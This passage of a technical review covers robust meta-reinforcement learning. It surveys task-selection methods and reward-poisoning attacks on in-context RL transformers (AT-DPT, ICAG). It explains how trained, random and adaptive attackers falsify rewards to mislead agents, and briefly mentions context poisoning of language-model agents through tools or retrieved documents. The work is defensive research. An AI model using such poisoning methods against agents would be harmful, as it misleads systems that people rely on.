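Follow-ups from an overlapping group of researchers have mostly dropped the generator and instead select tasks by predicted loss, as MPTS does. *Fast and Robust* treats this selection as its own decision problem, in which the state is the learner's current weights, the action is the set of tasks to train on, and the reward is the resulting fall in the tail-average loss.

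Collapse is a danger here too. In meta-RL, MPTS generalised worse and became less robust without a suitable share of random tasks in each batch. *Fast and Robust* rewards variety within the batch, which lets it choose from pools up to 64 times the size of the batch. This bonus serves a similar purpose to AR-MAML's penalty, but it keeps the selected tasks apart from one another, while the penalty keeps the whole distribution near the original.

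Predictions can be out of date because the predictor learns from losses measured before the learner's latest update. Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026) call this temporal lag in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*. Suppose the losses on two tasks are 5 and 4, and the update lowers the first to 3 without changing the second. The second task is now harder, but a predictor trained on the old losses still ranks the first as harder. Wen and colleagues prove a bound on the prediction error that includes a lag term proportional to the learning rate. AR-MAML's generator also uses outdated losses, which is consistent with the finding that its sine-wave tasks ended up easier than the original ones.

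Their remedy is to train the predictor, a Transformer, to take the latest batch of tasks and losses and forecast the losses after the next update. They train it on past pairs of consecutive batches, giving older pairs less weight. This also helps with the other weakness they identify, that a single small batch gives little information about the rest of the task space. If the predictor captures the trend in the losses, the lag term in the bound depends on the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate cuts the term to a quarter instead of a half. The bound still contains the predictor's own error, and the proof does not guarantee that this error is small.

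Wen and colleagues report that their method ranks task difficulty more accurately and improves performance in meta-RL, in robots with randomised physics and in training language models to reason. For language models, they select questions that the model answers correctly about half the time. Their baselines for the control problems include MPTS and the tail-average method but not AR-MAML, so whether predicting hard tasks works better than generating them remains open.

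## 2025 to 2026: corrupted rewards and agents that learn in context

AR-MAML and its successors choose the agent's tasks, but the agent always receives correct rewards for them. False rewards can't mislead an ordinary policy after training, because it chooses actions from the current state alone. An agent that adapts uses rewards to infer which task it faces, so an attacker who falsifies them can mislead it even after training.

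### Learning without changing the weights

In-context reinforcement learning uses a transformer trained on many tasks. Much like RL², the transformer adapts to a new task by using its recent experience as input while its weights stay fixed. Algorithm Distillation is one way to train such an agent. It trains the transformer to imitate the learning histories of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, so that it reproduces the improvement from one episode to the next.

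The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, learns from correct answers instead. Each training example consists of a record $D$ of interactions with a task, a state $s$, and the best action $a^\star$ in that state. The record can come from random play. Training minimises

$$-\log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid D, s)$$

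The agent explores even though this loss contains no exploration bonus. When the record is short, several actions could still be best, so the most accurate prediction spreads its probability over them. The agent draws its action from this prediction, which narrows as the record grows. With a large enough network and unlimited training data, DPT would choose each action with a probability equal to the chance that it is best, given the record. This is posterior sampling, which in bandit problems is the same as Thompson sampling.

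### How two false rewards change the choice

One example is a bandit with two arms. In half of all tasks, arm A gives a reward of 1 on 80 per cent of pulls and arm B on 20 per cent, and every other pull gives 0. In the other half, the rates are swapped. Each win on A multiplies the odds that A is the better arm by four, and each loss on A divides them by four.

Suppose A is the better arm and the agent has pulled it five times, with four wins and one loss. The odds in favour of A are $4^{4-1} = 64$ to 1. If an attacker changes two of the wins to losses, the odds become $4^{2-3}$, or 1 to 4, and the agent will probably pull B next.

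An agent that expected such attacks would interpret the same record differently. Suppose it knows that an attacker intercepts 40 per cent of rewards and turns those from the better arm into 0. The better arm then appears to win in 48 per cent of pulls, while the worse arm still wins in 20 per cent. Two wins and three losses now give odds of $(0.48/0.2)^2 \times (0.52/0.8)^3 \approx 1.6$ to 1 in favour of A being the better arm.

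| Record for arm A | What the agent assumes | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 4 wins, 1 loss | No attack | 98% |
| 2 wins, 3 losses | No attack | 20% |
| 2 wins, 3 losses | Attacks on the better arm | 61% |

This correction cannot work against every attack. If the attacker also turned the worse arm's rewards into 1, and intercepted 37.5 per cent of them, both arms would appear to win half the time. The rewards would then contain no information, so no agent could do better than guessing.

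### Training the attackers and the transformer together

Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, used adversarial training to teach a transformer this kind of correction, and called the result AT-DPT. Earlier work on reward poisoning mostly corrupted rewards while a single policy was learning its weights. They believe they are the first to study reward poisoning in meta-RL.

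At each step, the attacker gets to replace the reward with probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, the agent sees the true reward. The attacker knows the true reward and the agent's action, while the agent doesn't know which rewards are false. In the basic bandit experiments, an attack is one number per arm, $\phi(i)$, which the attacker adds to the reward from arm $i$. The attacker maximises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h \bar r_h\Big] \;-\; \lambda \max\big(0,\; \lVert\phi\rVert_2 - B\big)$$

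where $\bar r_h$ is the true reward at step $h$, $B$ is the budget, and $\lambda$ is 10. Attackers that add random amounts pay a further penalty for too much variance.

The main bandit experiments let the attacker change 40 per cent of rewards, with a budget of 3 that limits the size of each change but not the total over an episode. This is a strong attack, because the arms' true averages lie between 0 and 1, and an attacker that uses the full budget on every change to the best arm makes that arm's average appear to fall by 1.2. The budget is soft, since the attacker still benefits from exceeding it by 1 if this lowers the agent's return by more than 10 points.

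The transformer first goes through DPT's ordinary training on true rewards. Adversarial training then repeats the following round, with 200 tasks in parallel and a separate attacker for each:

1. The transformer plays one episode of each task, which is 500 steps in the bandit experiments. Its own record contains the corrupted rewards, and the attacker keeps a record of the true ones.
2. Each attacker updates its numbers with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, to lower the true return.
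3. The transformer trains on its corrupted records to predict the action that is best under the true rewards.

Step 3 needs an oracle that knows the best action, so the transformer learns through supervised learning and, unlike RARL's protagonist, does not have to discover a defence by trial and error. In the bandit experiments, 20 rounds took about 24 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 3.4 hours for the ordinary training.

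The oracle is the method's main practical limitation, as Sasnauskas and colleagues acknowledge. When they replaced 30 per cent of the correct labels with the second-best arm, regret rose from 24 to 41 under attack and from 13 to 26 without an attack. In *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train an in-context agent to estimate each action's value from rewards and transitions instead of copying labels. A similar change might make AT-DPT less dependent on an oracle, provided that the true rewards are available during training.

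### Results on bandits

The test tasks have five arms. Each arm's average reward comes from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and individual rewards vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. The table gives the total regret over 500 steps, averaged over ten repetitions, and lower is better. An agent that chose arms at random would have an expected regret of about 167.

| Algorithm | Attack trained for this algorithm | Attack trained for Thompson sampling | Random attack | No attack |
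|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 29.8 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| DPT | 59.4 | 62.0 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 92.5 | 90.4 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| crUCB | 82.5 | 82.0 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

The last two rows are classical algorithms designed for corrupted rewards. crUCB, for example, discards each arm's highest and lowest rewards before estimating the average. Both did badly with the settings their designers recommend, so Sasnauskas and colleagues adjusted them to get better results.

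Against trained attackers, AT-DPT's regret is less than half of DPT's and less than 40 per cent of crUCB's. The comparison with DPT is more informative because both transformers have already learned which kinds of task are likely, while the classical algorithms start without that knowledge. Without an attack, adversarial training raised regret by only 1.5. If DPT's regret under attack is 35 points higher than AT-DPT's, adversarial training lowers average regret once attacks occur in more than about 4 per cent of uses.

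A further experiment tested a version of AT-DPT trained only against random attacks. Against attackers trained to target DPT, this version had a regret of 40, compared with 60 for DPT and 24 for the full method. Training against random attacks therefore accounted for a little over half of the improvement, and training against learned attackers accounted for the rest.

### The random attack that did the most damage

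The random attack adds a randomly chosen number to each arm's rewards and stays within the same budget. It raised AT-DPT's regret to 38.7, which is 60 per cent higher than under the attack trained for AT-DPT and higher than plain Thompson sampling's regret under random attacks. The trained attacker could have chosen any of these random shifts but did less damage, so it had not found the worst attack, or anything close to it.

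This undermines the theoretical argument for AT-DPT. Sasnauskas and colleagues reason that, at an equilibrium between agent and attackers, guarantees for the trained attack extend to any other attack within the budget. They leave the proof that training reaches such an equilibrium to future work. The results under the random attack show that training did not reach one, at least in this experiment, and the gap remained after 400 rounds of training.

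One possible explanation is that a trained attack gives the agent information about which arm is best. An attacker trained to mislead the agent will usually lower the best arm's rewards and raise those of others. An agent that has seen many such attacks can learn that the arm with occasional, implausibly low rewards is probably the best one, whereas random shifts provide no such clue.

Results on linear bandits, where an arm's average reward depends on known features, fit this explanation. AT-DPT's regret was 2.5 under the attack trained for it and 3.9 with no attack. The uncertainty intervals for these two values overlap, but AT-DPT's regret was also below 3.9 under the attacks trained for each of the other algorithms. DPT had a regret of 71 and CRLinUCB, a classical robust method, had a regret of 35, each under the attack trained for it.

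The attackers were also easier to train against the other algorithms, which were fixed, than against AT-DPT, which changed throughout training. For the test, Sasnauskas and colleagues used attackers from a different training run, so AT-DPT could not rely on having adapted to one particular attacker. But these attackers had not been trained against the agent they faced. A new attacker trained against the frozen agent, as in RARL's test, would be more demanding.

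### Attackers that respond to the agent

The attacks described so far add the same amount to an arm's rewards throughout the episode. An adaptive attacker can change its strategy in response to the agent's behaviour. Sasnauskas and colleagues built one from a second transformer, which takes in the agent's actions and true rewards and outputs the next reward to show the agent. They trained one version of AT-DPT against fixed attackers and another against adaptive ones. The table again gives regret with 40 per cent of rewards open to attack. Both trained attackers targeted AT-DPT.

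| Algorithm | Adaptive attack | Fixed attack | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT, trained on fixed attacks | 88.1 | 22.8 | 39.7 | 13.8 |
| AT-DPT, trained on adaptive attacks | 37.1 | 38.0 | 41.4 | 21.3 |
| DPT | 97.9 | 61.6 | 37.3 | 12.1 |
| Thompson sampling | 90.2 | 106.3 | 34.1 | 9.1 |
| crUCB | 85.1 | 88.4 | 32.0 | 15.8 |

Training on fixed attacks gave almost no protection against adaptive ones. The differences between 88.1 and the three results for other algorithms are well within the uncertainty of about 20 points on each result. When the attacker could change only 10 per cent of rewards, training on fixed attacks seemed to give some protection, with a regret of 45 compared with 60 for DPT, but these intervals also overlap.

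The version trained on adaptive attacks performed much better against them but worse at everything else. Its regret against fixed attacks was two thirds higher, a disadvantage Sasnauskas and colleagues describe as quite small. They suggest training against a mix of both kinds of attacker but have not yet tried it.

### Do larger budgets make stronger attacks?

In another experiment, AT-DPT was trained with a budget of 1 and tested with larger budgets. The table gives its regret under attacks trained against it and under random attacks.

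| Test budget | AT-DPT, trained attack | DPT, trained attack | AT-DPT, random attack | Thompson sampling, random attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.3 | 35.0 | 31.7 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 28.5 | 63.5 | 38.5 | 31.6 |
| 5 | 34.9 | 58.7 | 69.8 | 54.9 |

AT-DPT's regret under trained attacks hardly rose when the attack budget tripled, which supports the claim that its robustness carries over to larger attacks. The test at a budget of 5 is less convincing because the attackers had probably not finished learning. Thompson sampling's regret under the attack trained against it was 94 at a budget of 3 but only 65 at a budget of 5, although a larger budget cannot make the best possible attack weaker. Random attacks at a budget of 5 doubled AT-DPT's regret.

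At the smallest budget, Thompson sampling had a regret of 30.1 under the attack trained against it, almost the same as AT-DPT's 29.3. Adversarial training therefore gained very little over a standard algorithm when the false rewards were modest. Most of its advantage comes from attacks so large that the false rewards look unlike anything the task could produce, and a cautious attacker could avoid such attacks.

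### Grids and three-dimensional rooms

In a bandit, the agent's action affects only its next reward. In Darkroom2, a grid of 25 cells, the agent also has to find its way. One hidden goal gives a reward of 1 per step and another gives 2, and an episode lasts 200 steps. The attacker can raise or lower a reward by 1 or leave it alone. Its budget of 10, which limits the Euclidean length of the change, barely restricts it, because changing the reward for all 125 combinations of cell and action would have a length of only 11.2.

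The table shows the average true return, so higher is better. Natural policy gradient and Q-learning are ordinary algorithms that each trained for 100 episodes in the test environment first.

| Algorithm | Attack trained for this algorithm | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 242 | 258 | 267 |
| DPT | 144 | 266 | 307 |
| Natural policy gradient | 229 | 235 | 242 |
| Q-learning | 225 | 229 | 226 |

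Adversarial training again helped greatly against trained attacks, but it reduced the return by 13 per cent when there was no attack. By the same calculation as for the bandits, it gives a net benefit only if trained attacks occur in more than about 29 per cent of uses. Natural policy gradient came close to AT-DPT's return under attack, so AT-DPT's main advantage over it is speed, because AT-DPT needs no practice episodes in the new environment.

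In one attack midway through training, the attacker raised the reward at the better goal from 2 to 3, a value absent from DPT's ordinary training. The agent ended up staying at a cell with a low reward, but by the next round it had learned to ignore the change. The attack worked by making a good reward unfamiliar, which someone designing attacks by hand might not have thought of.

In Miniworld, the agent sees small camera images of a room with four boxes and earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends next to the right one. When the attacker could change 40 per cent of rewards, AT-DPT averaged 105 and DPT averaged 70, each under an attack trained against it. Without an attack, AT-DPT scored 113 and DPT scored 110. PPO, after 100 episodes of practice, scored about 84 under both attacks, but it did about as well as AT-DPT when the attacker could change only 10 per cent of rewards. No attacker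 was trained against PPO, so its scores may overstate its robustness. These tests show that AT-DPT can work with images, but choosing among four boxes is a small problem.

*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) has since extended DPT to larger and more varied sets of tasks. Sasnauskas and colleagues had suggested applying their method to an earlier Vintix model, which would test it on a much wider range of problems. They also see a use for it in language-model agents, whose context an attacker can poison through external tools or retrieved documents, but none of their experiments involve such agents.

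### Other disturbances, with and without a trained adversary

AT-DPT learns to handle false rewards, but the paper leaves attacks on observations and actions for future work. *Efficiently Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Generalization and Adaptation* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) covers some of these with a different kind of training. Its method, ICAG, creates several disturbed versions of each task. The disturbance sometimes overrides the agent's action in a grid world, distorts the observations in a robot-arm task, and applies forces to other simulated robots. The transformer learns the best action for each disturbed version, so at test time it has to infer both the task and the disturbance from its record.

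The disturbances in training are random draws or fixed networks that nobody has optimised against the agent, so ICAG is not adversarial training in the strict sense. Dong and colleagues chose not to optimise them because solving a max-min problem for each of many training tasks would take too much computation, and a badly chosen set of adversaries can make the policy too cautious. They tested the max-min approach on a simulated runner, using RARL to produce the correct actions for each task, and found that ICAG with ten disturbances per task generalised better to changes in mass and friction.

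To test robustness to forces, they trained an adversary against each finished policy. When a cart had to swing up a pole, ICAG's return was 167 without an attack and 161 with one, while DPT's was 146 and 144. ICAG scored higher in both cases but lost slightly more to the adversary. It seems to have become better at the task in general, perhaps because its training was more varied. When the cart had to keep the pole balanced for a sparse reward, the adversary reduced both methods' returns from 199 to 20 or less, so random disturbances in training did not protect against an adversary that strong.

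### Is the agent correcting its beliefs?

Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that AT-DPT performs posterior sampling with a "corrected" posterior, much like the agent that expected attacks in the two-armed example. But it is doubtful that a trained DPT samples from a posterior at all. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested two properties that any posterior sampler must have.

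The first is that records with the same evidence lead to the same choice. In the example, four wins followed by a loss must give the same probabilities as a loss followed by four wins. The second is that if the model generates possible continuations of its own record, its predictions after them must on average equal its current prediction, because any expected change should already be reflected in that prediction.

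Trained transformers consistently violated the first condition in three kinds of bandit problem, even when their decisions closely resembled Thompson sampling. The second condition requires a model that also predicts rewards, so Chen, Du and colleagues built two versions of DPT that do, and both violated it. Forcing the transformer to ignore the order of entries in the record did not remove the violations.

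They did not test AT-DPT, and its low regret under trained attacks doesn't depend on the explanation. But without a true posterior, the theory of posterior sampling cannot predict how AT-DPT will behave under an attack it was not trained against. Under adaptive attacks, the order of the rewards does contain information about the attacker, and a good agent should use it.

The theory is firmer for classification, a simpler problem. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that a simplified transformer, adversarially trained on many classification tasks, can classify robustly in new tasks from ordinary examples alone. Standard training cannot achieve the same robustness even with unlimited data. This supports the idea that a model can learn robustness once and apply it to new tasks in context. The proof does not cover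 agents whose choices determine what they see next. False rewards do much of their damage in that setting, because an agent that wrongly gives up on an arm also stops collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake.
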